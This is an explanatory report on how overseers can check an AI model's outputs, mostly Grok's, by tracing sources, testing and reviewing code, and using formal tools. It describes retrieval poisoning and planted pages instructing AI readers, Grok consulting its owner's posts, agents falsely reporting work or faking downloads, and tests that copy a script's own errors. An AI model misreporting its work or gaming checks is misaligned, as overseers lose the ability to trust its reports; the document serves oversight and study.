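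### A score that matches its source and is still doubtful

Suppose Grok writes that Grok 4.5 answered 38.4% of the questions correctly on DeepSearchQA, a test that requires several searches per question. The checker finds the same figure in SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 card, as revised on 20 July 2026. The card is a primary source and states the figure explicitly, so a simple checker would return "supported".

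A query for contrary evidence would also have turned up a version of the card without a revision date, apparently the original, and the August card for Grok 4.6. RelBench, which appears in two of the three cards, tests predictions from databases and has nothing to do with web search.

| Document | Grok 4.5, DeepSearchQA | Opus 4.8, DeepSearchQA | Grok 4.5, RelBench | Opus 4.8, RelBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
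| Grok 4.5 card, 14 July | 85.3% | 84.8% | 38.4% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4.5 card, revised 20 July | 38.4% | 40.7% | 38.4% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4.6 card, revised 17 August | 85.3% | 84.8% | not listed | not listed |

In the revised July card, two models have the same scores, to a tenth of a percentage point, on two unrelated tests, which would be a remarkable coincidence. The revised card also has a note that SpaceXAI ran DeepSearchQA on its own internal implementation, but the August card has the same note next to the figure of 85.3%, so the note doesn't explain the difference. SpaceXAI has not publicly explained it, and a checker shouldn't guess at an explanation.

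The checker can return separate verdicts on two claims. The claim that SpaceXAI published a figure of 38.4% is supported. The evidence conflicts on whether Grok 4.5 answered 38.4% of the questions correctly, and it favours 85.3%. Two documents give 85.3% and only one gives 38.4%, but this is weaker evidence than it might seem, because all three come from the same company and the August figure may be a copy of the earlier one. A new run of the test would be better evidence.

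The number chosen for comparison affects what a reader concludes about the next model, Grok 4.6, which scored 81.6%. That would be a large improvement on 38.4%, but it is a small decline from 85.3%. An overseer who checked each number separately against a primary source could approve a sentence that gets the direction of change wrong.

### Citations that do not support the sentence

A link beside a sentence makes the sentence look checked, but the source may not support it. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, found that citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences written by four search tools of that time, and that 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence.

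*AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar, 2025), from Columbia University's Tow Center, tested eight AI search tools on a related skill. Each tool was given extracts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and address of each article. Grok 3 was wrong 94% of the time, and 154 of its 200 citations led to error pages. Identifying an article from an extract is an unusual task that an ordinary search engine handles well, so the result doesn't mean that Grok 3 got 94% of its facts wrong. The dead links are more telling, because readers can't use them to check a claim.

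The following more recent tests used ordinary questions, but none included Grok. *SourceCheckup* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) checked medical answers and found that even for GPT-4o with web search, the cited sources did not support about 30% of statements. Later that year, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers to news questions, and found serious sourcing problems in 31% of them. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) examined search tools and the "deep research" modes that write long reports, and found citation accuracy between 40% and 80%. Evidence on the citations of recent Grok models is missing but would be fairly cheap to collect.

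A program can catch dead links and invented quotations by opening the address and searching the page for the quoted words, but a model has to judge whether a genuine passage supports the sentence that cites it. An overseer should record whether the sentence is true separately from whether its citation supports it, because a true sentence with a useless citation needs only a better source. If the checker records only that the citation failed, training could teach Grok to leave out the fact.

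### Planted pages and copied pages

People can publish pages to influence AI models. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots, including Grok, on 15 false stories from Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Russian sites. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers. xAI is not known to have responded publicly to this finding.

In *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure. They questioned four chatbots, again including a version of Grok, and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. Such references appeared mostly when reliable outlets had written little on the subject. The two results are compatible, because NewsGuard chose stories that it knew the network had spread. A planted page is most likely to be cited when few other pages cover the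 subject, and in that case a checker that searches again will probably find the same page.

An attacker can mislead a checker by planting a few pages among the sources it searches. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five texts per target question to a collection of millions, and the model gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. Getting pages to rank high in a real search engine is harder than adding texts to a research collection, but an attacker can make this easier by choosing an obscure question. A planted page may also contain instructions for AI readers, such as to declare the page trustworthy, so the checker has to treat everything it retrieves as evidence and never as instructions.

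Copied claims are more common than planted ones and usually aren't meant to deceive. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Grok 4.20 had a non-hallucination rate of 78% on AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis listed a hallucination rate of 22% for an early version of the same model. These figures are a single measurement, because The Decoder was reporting Artificial Analysis' result, so any mistake Artificial Analysis made would appear on both pages.

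The checker should count independent sources instead of pages. It traces each page back to whoever made the observation and, if a page names no source, looks for wording or errors it shares with other pages. For the fuel price, ten news articles based on one press release count as one source, while the supplier's invoice and the city's published accounts are closer to two.

Checkers should also keep a dated copy of each page. The two versions of the Grok 4.5 card give different DeepSearchQA scores but have the same title and cover date, 14 July 2026, so a reference to "the Grok 4.5 card of 14 July" could mean either. With a stored copy, a later reader can see which version the checker used, and the evidence remains available if the publisher changes or removes the page.

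### When the search leads back to Grok or its owner

When Grok 3 came out, the Columbia Journalism Review pointed out that Grok draws directly on posts from X, which Musk owns and regards as an authoritative source of news. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described Grok 4 as weighing posts by X users, including Musk.

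In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and demanded a one-word answer. Willison could see from the log that Grok had searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before it replied, which he could not have learned from the answer alone.

xAI responded within days. It explained that Grok 4, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then looked for what xAI or Musk had said, in order to align itself with the company. The company described a second problem at the same time. When users asked for Grok's surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about an earlier incident in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI changed the instructions that Grok receives before each conversation, and published the change. The new text told Grok to rely on its own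 analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

In the surname case, the support for Grok's answer was circular, because Grok's own output had led people to write the pages it later retrieved as evidence. A checker that ran the same search would have found the same meme and confirmed the answer. Changing Grok's instructions doesn't protect such a checker unless the checker gets a similar instruction. A filter on the search results can remove the pages altogether, whereas an instruction only makes their use less likely.

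Grokipedia can also make checking circular. xAI launched it in October 2025 as an encyclopedia written by Grok, with some articles adapted from Wikipedia. Finding Grok's claim in Grokipedia doesn't support the claim, since a Grok model wrote both. If the article was adapted from Wikipedia, finding the claim in both encyclopedias still counts as only one source. Other companies' models can also repeat claims from Grokipedia. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to a little more than a dozen questions. An overseer who used GPT-5.2 as an independent check on Grok could therefore have been given Grok's own claim as confirmation. OpenAI told the newspaper that its search draws on a broad range of public sources and viewpoints. xAI replied "Legacy media lies", which did not address the problem.

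Written source rules can break most of these loops. For Grok, a sensible set would exclude Grokipedia and posts that quote Grok. It would allow a post on X as evidence of what its author said, but not as evidence that the statement is true. Claims about xAI or Musk would need a source outside the company where one exists, and claims about law or official statistics would need the original publication. Developers can easily enforce some of these rules, because xAI's API lets them limit Grok's web searches to chosen sites or exclude sites, and filter searches of X by account and date.

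A strict rule, such as a list of approved sites, can exclude the first accurate report of an event for hours or days if that report is a post by a witness. Whoever writes the list also decides which outlets count as reliable, and others may dispute that decision. When only excluded sources support a claim, a verdict of "not found" is better than "contradicted", because the claim then goes to a person who can look at those sources and decide.

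## Checking long code by running it and reviewing it

An overseer can't check steps 6 to 8 of the bus answer against a web page, because the figures for yearly distance, electricity and diesel come from a 300-line script that Grok wrote. Running the script in various ways is usually quicker than reading all 300 lines, and it often finds more errors.

Suppose that Grok had made a mistake with units. The script takes the diesel bus's fuel economy from an American manufacturer's data sheet, which gives 7.06 miles per gallon. It correctly converts 60,000 km to miles and divides by 7.06, but reports the result, about 5,280, as litres. The figure is in gallons, and the bus needs about 20,000 litres. The mistake cuts the yearly diesel bill from 30,000 to about 7,900, so the diesel bus now looks cheaper by about 213,000 instead of 6,100. The diesel bus was already slightly cheaper, so the conclusion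 stays the same and wouldn't make the department suspicious.

### Eight checks, from cheap to expensive

The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. The first three take seconds or minutes of computer time. Most of the others also need a person or a model to work out what the correct result should be.

| Check | A fault it could catch in the bus script | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
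| Build and type checks | Text where a number belongs | Wrong numbers |
| Static analysis | A division that fails if a route has no trips | Mistakes about what the data mean |
| Existing tests | Damage to code the city already uses | Most faults in new features |
| New tests written from the request | Weekend trips missing from the yearly total | Requirements the tester didn't think of |
| Comparison with a trusted program or calculation | Gallons reported as litres | Mistakes that both share |
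| Random inputs | A crash on a route that runs past midnight | Wrong answers that look normal |
| End-to-end run | A download address that no longer works | Faults that this run's data don't trigger |
| Review by a model that can run the code | A summer timetable applied to the whole year | Whatever the model overlooks |

A build turns source code into something a computer can run, and a type check confirms that each operation receives the right kind of data. Neither catches the fuel mistake, because litres and gallons are both plain numbers in the code. Programmers can prevent such mistakes by giving each unit its own type, so that the check fails when gallons are used in place of litres, but few people do this in a short script. Static analysis searches code for known patterns of error without running it. It is good at finding unclosed files and common security holes, but it would miss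 the fuel mistake because dividing miles by miles per gallon is valid arithmetic and matches no such pattern.

A test runs part of the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Existing tests mainly show whether a change has broken something that used to work. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, scores each fix with two sets of tests, which Epoch AI calls Fail-to-Pass and Pass-to-Pass. Fail-to-Pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved, while Pass-to-Pass tests passed before and should still pass. The bus script is new and has no tests of its own, although the city's program for reading route records may have some.

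Somebody therefore has to write new tests, and where the expected results come from matters more than how many tests there are. Suppose Grok takes the expected results from its own script. It runs the fuel calculation for 60,000 km, gets 5,280, and writes a test that expects 5,280. The script would pass this test and a hundred more like it, because each repeats the script's mistake. If somebody corrected the script, these tests would fail. A tester who has seen only the department's request can't copy the script's mistakes, and might think to check that the yearly total includes weekends.

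Such a tester may still not know how many litres to expect. *Aletheia* (2026) mentions this as a common weakness of automatic test writing. Generated tests often don't run all of the code, and the right result is hard to specify for open-ended tasks.

The expected result can come from a source that is already trusted. The city's fuel accounts show that its current diesel buses burn about a litre every three kilometres, so 60,000 km should take about 20,000 litres. The script's figure is too low by a factor of 3.8, which is the number of litres in a US gallon. This suggests that the script confused the two units.

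A rough calculation only catches large errors. If the true consumption were 20,500 litres instead of 20,000, the electric bus would be cheaper, but nobody could detect that 2.5% difference with an estimate of a litre every three kilometres. To detect it, the overseer would need a second, independently written program that works from the same route records. If an older, slower program already does the job, it can serve as the reference. SpaceXAI uses this method in an internal test of kernels, small programs that do a single calculation on a graphics chip. Grok's kernel has to compile and match the output of a reference model before its speed counts.

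Random inputs help when no reference exists. A program generates thousands of route tables, runs the script on each, and checks for crashes or broken rules. One rule might be that the order of the rows makes no difference, and another that twice as many trips need twice as much fuel. The script with the gallon mistake passes both checks, so they would miss it. A fault that affects one input in 1,000 has a 63% chance of showing up in 1,000 runs and a 95% chance in 3,000. But if the program never generates a route that runs past midnight, more runs won't reveal a fault that only such routes trigger.

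In an end-to-end run, the overseer runs the whole script from start to finish on a clean computer with real data. This catches missing files, changed data formats and parts that work separately but don't fit together. If a failure would do serious damage, it may be worth formally proving that the code meets its specification.

### When the parts pass and the whole does not

Checking only one part of a system can mislead, as an experiment with Grok 4.6 shows. SpaceXAI gave an early version of the model the task of speeding up the software that runs Grok's own chat service. The model could try anything, but it had to verify a gain in the complete system before opening a pull request (a proposal to change the shared code). In five hours it worked through 297 possible improvements and discarded those that produced no measurable gain in the complete system, including several that had passed microbenchmarks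 (small speed tests of one component). It opened seven pull requests, and SpaceXAI put three of the changes into production. Together, those three changes let the service produce text 1.5% faster and read users' input 3.1% faster.

A component can become faster without much effect on the speed of the whole system. If it accounts for 2% of the running time, doubling its speed saves only 1%. The change may save nothing if the rest of the system was waiting for something else, or if the faster version uses memory that another component needs.

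Trying many changes also produces some lucky results. If 297 useless changes each had a 5% chance of looking faster through random variation in timing, about 15 of them would look like improvements. The complete system's speed also varies from run to run, so repeating the final measurement is as important as making it end to end. SpaceXAI did not explain why four of the seven pull requests had not reached production. A speed test can't show whether Grok's answers stayed equally good, and it is not public whether anyone checked this.

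InferenceEval, another of SpaceXAI's internal tests, penalizes this kind of error. Grok changes the code of the company's production system, and hidden tests check first the part it changed, then how that part works with the rest of the system. If the code fails the second check, its score on the first drops to zero. Grok 4.6 scored 46.9%, the highest of the seven models listed.

The difference between parts and whole is even larger in ProgramBench, where a model must rebuild a program from its documentation and a compiled copy, without seeing the source code. SpaceXAI reported in July that Grok 4.5's programs passed 57.2% of the behavioural tests, but no model tested had fully rebuilt more than 0.5% of the programs. An overseer who used the test pass rate to estimate how many programs were ready to use would greatly overestimate the number.

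### Tests that pass wrong code

Code can also pass every test and still be unacceptable because of something the tests don't check. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how often experienced developers find such code unacceptable. Four maintainers (the people who decide which changes enter a project) from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

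The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of these, so their verdicts are fairly noisy. To allow for this, METR divided the models' approval rates by 68%. Even after the correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Many of these rejections were about style or a project's conventions, which may not matter to someone who only wants a number from a script. In others, the patch broke unrelated code or failed to solve the reported problem. The study probably overstates the gap for current models, since the newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after the first review.

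In METR's sample, the tests seldom had the opposite fault of rejecting correct code. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where both faults were common. OpenAI used models to screen the benchmark's 731 public tasks, and five software engineers reviewed each suspicious task. The company estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct code because they required details that the task never mentioned. Others covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers identified insufficient coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while a review by AI agents under human supervision found it in only 4.1%, perhaps because the agents had trouble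 detecting what was missing.

OpenAI withdrew its earlier advice to use SWE-Bench Pro. In July, SpaceXAI had reported that Grok 4.5 solved 64.7% of the benchmark. Mistakes in the tests could have made that figure too high or too low, and they don't necessarily cancel out.

An overseer can look for gaps in a set of tests by breaking the code on purpose, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and seeing whether any test fails. Programmers call this mutation testing. It shows whether the tests detect changes to the code, but not whether their expected results are right, so the tests that wrongly expect 5,280 litres would still catch most of these changes.

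Newer benchmarks try to measure more directly what maintainers want. FrontierCode scores patches against tests and criteria that maintainers wrote. The criteria include style and whether the patch changes more than it should. The company Cognition ran the tests, and SpaceXAI reported scores of 61.3% for Grok 4.6 and 56.6% for Grok 4.5. The criteria are still a substitute for the maintainers' decisions, but they cover faults that ordinary tests can't detect.

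### Review by a model

A reviewer can ask whether the script does what the department needs, which no fixed set of tests fully captures. Professional code reviewers are expensive and miss a lot, so developers have trained models to help them or do the first review.

OpenAI's CriticGPT was an early example of a model trained to critique code. Developers need to know which bugs the code contains to train or test such a critic. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each one as if they had found it in a review. To keep the bugs difficult to find, the contractors tried to write ones that an existing critic would miss at least once in three attempts. They then ranked critiques of the altered code, and training made CriticGPT more likely to write the kind they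 ranked highly.

For the evaluation, contractors rated critiques side by side without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The researchers compared three arrangements:

- CriticGPT alone caught far more of the inserted bugs than people alone, but it also invented more bugs and complained more often about trivialities.
- People alone invented the fewest bugs and missed the most real ones. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each review, and were allowed to run the code.
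- People who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote critiques about as complete as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone but more than people alone.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time, where 50% would mean the help made no difference. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

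McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". Most of this data was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the problem seriously lowered the answer's quality. Without a critique, second contractors gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

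The difference between 24% and 6% is less impressive than it looks because the 24% comes only from answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and these were probably worse than average. Some contractors may also have accepted a critique because it sounded convincing. Still, the experiment shows that some answers first rated "flawless" had real faults that a critic could find.

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code and could not open other files. A reviewer with the same limits would see nothing wrong with the line in the bus script that divides distance by fuel economy. The reviewer has to open the manufacturer's data sheet to learn that fuel economy is in miles per gallon, and can then run the script to confirm that its "litres" are gallons.

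OpenAI's later code reviewer can read the whole repository and run code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms with this access than when it saw only the proposed change. Training it specifically for review improved it further. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that the reviewer examined every pull request inside OpenAI and, by October 2025, more than 100,000 external ones a day.

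Two measures describe such a reviewer. Precision is the share of its comments that are right, and recall is the share of real faults that it finds. Users who get too many false alarms may stop reading the comments, so Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall for higher precision. In their formula, a comment is worth making only if this quantity is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

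Suppose a correct review comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes a further 10 minutes. A comment is then worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If fixing the fault would save only 4 minutes, as with a spelling mistake in a private notebook, even a comment that is certainly right isn't worth the 5 minutes it takes to check.

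The best threshold depends on who reads the comments. When the bus script will be used to decide a large purchase, an overseer may be willing to check ten false alarms to find one misread unit. A programmer who gets comments on every small change probably won't tolerate that many false alarms.

Precision is hard to measure outside a test with known bugs, so companies often count how many comments people act on. At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote entirely on its own. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code.

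These shares are only a rough guide to precision. An author may ignore a correct comment because the fault is minor, or accept a wrong one because Codex can make the change in seconds. The shares also don't measure how many faults the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues estimated recall by testing the newer reviewer on faults that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. It found a large share of these even with little compute, but the test couldn't include faults that no one had noticed.

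Codex and its reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks, so their errors may well be correlated. Trębacz and colleagues monitor this by comparing the reviewer's results on code by Codex and by people. They considered it about equally effective on both, and the 46% and 53% are fairly close. But when they reduced the reviewer's computing budget, its detection of known faults fell more on Codex's code than on human code. This would be expected if a model were worse at detecting its own mistakes, although the faults in Codex's code may just have been more difficult to find.

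*The Verification Stack* (2026) describes another reviewer in daily use, a bot at OpenHands, which makes a coding agent. To evaluate the bot, OpenHands has a model list the suggestions from the bot and from people, and compare them with the merged code. It defines the bot's precision as the share of its suggestions that code authors adopted. It also calculates recall from adopted suggestions, so a bug that neither the bot nor a person noticed doesn't lower recall. The average time to merge a pull request fell by 58% after OpenHands introduced the bot. This is a real saving if the code is just as good, but careless reviewing would also shorten the time.

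The closest published figure for Grok comes from SecureCodeReview, an internal SpaceXAI test in which the model must repair the security faults in a realistic codebase without adding new ones. Grok 4.6 scored 58.7%, compared with 49.4% for Grok 4.5 and 64.1% for GPT-5.5. The score combines finding faults with fixing them, so it does not give Grok's precision or recall as a reviewer.

### Reports of work that never happened

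A coding agent usually ends a task with a short report, for instance that it corrected the fuel calculation and that all tests pass. Busy people often read only this report, but it may be false, so an overseer has to compare it with what the agent did.

SpaceXAI measures how truthfully agents report their work with an internal test called FalseClaimBench. The test compares an agent's statements about its edits, fixes and commands with the final state of the files it was working on. In July 2026, SpaceXAI reported that 84% of Grok 4.5's reports were fully true, against 59% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 38% for the Chinese model GLM 5.2.

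As with its hallucination test, SpaceXAI has not published the number of tasks, so the ranking is less certain than the general finding that such reports are often wrong. The company gave no FalseClaimBench result for Grok 4.6, or for Grok 4.7 when it announced that model in September, so it is unknown whether the rate has improved.

The final state of a workspace can show whether an agent edited a file, but many commands leave no trace there. If Grok reports that it ran the tests, the overseer has to look for the command and its output in the tool log. A true report can also leave out something important, such as a test the agent deleted because it kept failing.

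Agents seem especially prone to false reports when they can't finish a task. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) found that such agents often guessed, simulated a result or quietly switched to another source, and presented the answer as if nothing had gone wrong. Several models created a file and passed it off as one they had downloaded. The users had made ordinary requests and had not encouraged deception.

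A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence of what …*, describes 160 runs in which agents worked on a web page. Some runs failed, but the agents never reported a failure. A program detected the failures by comparing the final state of the page with a condition that the experimenter had set beforehand and not shown to the agent. When the agent's report and the program's result disagreed, the program's result counted.

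The transport department could likewise decide, before Grok starts, that the script must run on a clean computer and give a diesel figure within 10% of what the city's fuel accounts imply. If Grok then made the gallon mistake in the script and based its tests on that code, it could truthfully report that all tests pass, but the script would still fail the department's check.

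## Checking calculations and proofs with formal tools

A test shows only that code works on the inputs tested. Formal tools apply fixed rules to exact statements, and the strongest can prove that a program is correct for every input its specification allows. The simplest repeat a calculation, which is enough to check the arithmetic in the bus answer.

Step 12 of that answer compares two amounts. An electric bus costs 100,000 more to buy, and it saves 10,000 a year for 12 years. At a discount rate of 4%, a saving that arrives after t years is worth 10,000 / 1.04^t today, so the first is worth 9,615 and the twelfth 6,246. All twelve together are worth

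10,000 × (1 − 1.04^−12) / 0.04 = 93,851

This is 6,149 less than the extra price, so the diesel bus is cheaper. One line of code can confirm the figure.

But suppose Grok had forgotten to discount, which would have reversed its answer. A checker that only repeated Grok's arithmetic would miss the mistake, because 12 times 10,000 is 120,000. To catch it, the checker has to set up the calculation itself, from the department's question and the city's discount rate, and compare its result with Grok's.

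The formula also assumes that each saving arrives at the end of the year. If the savings arrived at the start, they would be worth 97,605, and the diesel bus would still be cheaper. But if the bus lasted 13 years, the savings would be worth 99,856 if they arrived at the end of each year and 103,851 if they arrived at the start, so the timing assumption would determine which bus is cheaper. Code can calculate both values, but somebody has to find out which assumption the city's accountants use.

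### What each tool can establish

Stronger tools answer more general questions, but they usually need more preparation.

| Tool | A question it could answer | What the answer covers |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation in code | Are the savings worth 93,851? | These numbers only |
| Computer algebra | Does the short formula equal the twelve discounted savings added together? | Every discount rate, with exceptions such as zero |
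| Constraint solver, such as Z3 | Could any fuel price up to 1.53 make the electric bus cheaper? | Every price in the range |
| Program verifier, such as Dafny | Does the script count every trip, whatever the route table? | Every input the specification allows |
| Proof assistant, such as Lean | Does the formula hold for any positive rate and any number of years? | Everything the theorem states |

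Computer algebra systems rearrange formulas instead of calculating with particular numbers, and they sometimes drop a condition. Many will simplify (x² − 1)/(x − 1) to x + 1, although the original has no value when x is 1. The savings formula also has an exception. It divides by the discount rate, so it fails at a rate of zero, where the savings are worth 120,000.

A constraint solver searches for values that meet a list of conditions. It either finds some, establishes that none exist, or stops without an answer. With the other inputs fixed, the electric bus becomes cheaper at a fuel price of about 1.533, so a solver could show that no price up to 1.53 makes it cheaper. Trying only 1.50, 1.51 and 1.52 would leave the prices in between unchecked.

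Dafny turns a program and its specification into many small questions for the solver Z3. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. A mistake in an AI-written proof can't get past the kernel unless the kernel is faulty. But Lean proofs must justify even steps that a mathematician would consider too obvious to write down.

### One inference, translated and checked

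Solvers can also check reasoning that contains no numbers. The example below follows one in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), with a bus scenario added. Let A stand for "the depot closes at night", B for "the buses charge in the street" and C for "the city needs street chargers". Grok has three premises: A is true, A implies B, and B implies C.

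Grok first concludes from A, and from "A implies B", that the buses charge in the street. To check this, the solver looks for a case in which both premises hold and the conclusion is false:

(A → B) and A and not B

No such case exists, so the step is valid. Grok then concludes that the city needs street chargers, but as its reasons it gives only B and "A implies B". The solver now looks for a case that fits

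(A → B) and B and not C

and finds one, in which A and B are true and C is false. The step fails. Its conclusion does follow from the three premises, but only with the help of "B implies C", which Grok did not cite. An overseer can repair the step by adding the missing reason, and would then know that the argument depends on it. Whether the depot really closes at night is a separate question, and the solver has no information about it.

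### Combining code with a model's opinion

Most arguments mix calculations with claims that nobody can easily put into symbols. VeryTrace, the system by Zhong and colleagues, handles the two differently. Its translation sorts the reasoning into four types of step:

- A "compute" step contains an expression that code can run, and the result the reasoning gave for it.
- An "assume" step brings in a premise from the question.
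- A "deduce" step draws an inference and names the rule it uses.
- A "conclude" step gives the final answer.

The system also records the current value of every variable. In the bus answer, the discounting formula would go into a compute step, with the yearly saving set to 10,000 and the number of years to 12.

Ordinary code then runs the expressions and compares the results with the recorded ones. It also tests any constraint from the question that has a mathematical form. Some constraints must hold throughout (a robot never enters a blocked square), and others only at the end (the robot reaches its target). A model judges whether constraints in ordinary language are met, whether each assumption fits the question, and whether each deduction and the conclusion follow. The list of permitted rules includes a catch-all called "direct deduction", so naming a rule does little to guarantee that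 a deduction is valid.

The share of checks that code can handle depends on the subject. Code handled 81% of the checks on computations in competition mathematics, but only 3% in puzzles about family relationships. For checks on constraints, the shares were 11% and under 1%, respectively.

Zhong and colleagues measured what the code contributes by having a model do all the checks that code normally does. Out of 30 competition problems, the full system got 27 right and the model-only version got 25, the same as with no checking. In 300 route-planning tasks, the full system succeeded 271 times and the model-only version 260 times. Chance could explain either difference.

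VeryTrace makes a fair number of mistakes as a checker. On elementary word problems from ProcessBench, it passed 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. Code rarely gets such simple arithmetic wrong, so most of the mistakes probably came from the translation or the model's judgements.

The number of checks is proportional to the number of steps, so a 300-step argument needs about 25 times as many as the bus answer, and each attempted repair has to be translated and checked again. Running code takes very little compute, so an overseer can recompute everything and save the model's time for deductions that could change the conclusion.

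### Checkers trained on formal verdicts

Kamoi and colleagues' method, FoVer, uses formal tools to train a checker instead of running the tools on each new answer. Models wrote solutions in formal notation, and Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle labelled each step right or wrong. The researchers then trained two small models on 40,000 labelled steps, half of them wrong. Human labels would have been expensive and less consistent. ProcessBench, for instance, discarded 30% of its annotated solutions because the annotators disagreed too much.

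The trained checkers score ordinary text, so nobody has to translate an answer first. On ProcessBench, the chance that a correct step scored higher than a faulty one rose from 76% to 86% for one model and from 67% to 77% for the other. The practical benefit was smaller, with average accuracy rising by less than two percentage points when the checkers picked the best of seven solutions to a mathematical problem.

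Formal labels can also make a checker pedantic. One solution harmlessly rounded 5.444… to 5.44 in an intermediate step. The untrained model scored this step 1.00, but the FoVer version scored it 0.68.

FoVer's formal guarantee covers only its training labels, though V and colleagues' survey lists it among the symbolic verifiers, a group they credit with such guarantees. The trained checker's verdict on a new step is a model's prediction, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) warns that such a checker can be gamed and is hard to inspect. FoVer's checker is better suited to finding suspicious steps in a long answer than to approving a step that code could check.

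### Proving that code meets its specification

In 2023 xAI listed formal verification right after scalable oversight among its research directions. It planned to develop Grok's reasoning on less ambiguous problems, where it could evaluate its systems "without human feedback or interaction with the real world". One immediate goal was to give formal guarantees that code is correct, especially for aspects of AI safety that allow such proofs. SpaceXAI's later internal tests of Grok's code, such as InferenceEval and the comparison of kernels with a reference model, run the code on chosen inputs, so they don't provide such guarantees.

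*LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2026) describes a ten-step workflow in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 did most of the work. Claude first rewrites a published algorithm in a standard form and points out anything ambiguous. It then drafts a contract, which specifies what must be true of the input and what the program guarantees about the output. A person reviews the rewritten algorithm and the contract, then locks the contract.

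After that the assistant works largely alone. It writes the program in both Python and Dafny, and runs the Python version on random inputs to check whether it satisfies the contract. It also proposes loop invariants, statements that stay true each time a loop repeats, and searches for counterexamples before trying to prove them, which avoids a lot of wasted effort. In seven cases where a proof kept failing after every other remedy, the search showed that the statement was false. The assistant then writes the proof and revises it until Dafny accepts the whole file. The person watches progress and suggests a new strategy when the assistant gets stuck.

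An assistant could also succeed by making the task easier, so the workflow has safeguards. The lock covers every definition the contract uses, because changing a definition can weaken the contract even when its text stays the same. Other checks reject a file if the assistant has told Dafny to accept a claim without proof.

With this workflow, Wesselink and colleagues verified 37 algorithms in about 74,500 lines of Dafny. The hardest algorithm checks whether a network stays connected after the loss of any two points. Verifying it took two weeks, and they know of no earlier machine-checked proof of it. Nineteen algorithms took one calendar day each, while the slowest took 123 days, including long periods without progress.

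These were well-known algorithms that were probably in Claude's training data, so new code may be harder. The researchers also made no comparison with people working without AI. In one of their most impressive cases, an algorithm for matching points in a network, the person only chose the problem and monitored progress. The assistant also developed the contract, so it is unclear how closely anyone reviewed it.

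Reviewing the contract is important because a proof shows only that the program satisfies the contract. If a contract for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will satisfy it. The contract also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

Fully proving the bus script correct would probably be a poor use of time. The script's gallon mistake came from misreading the units in a calculation, and if the author of the contract had misread them the same way, Dafny would have verified the faulty code. Proofs are more valuable for code that runs many times on inputs nobody can foresee, such as the part of a system that decides which commands an AI agent may execute.

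### Whether the formal statement means the same thing

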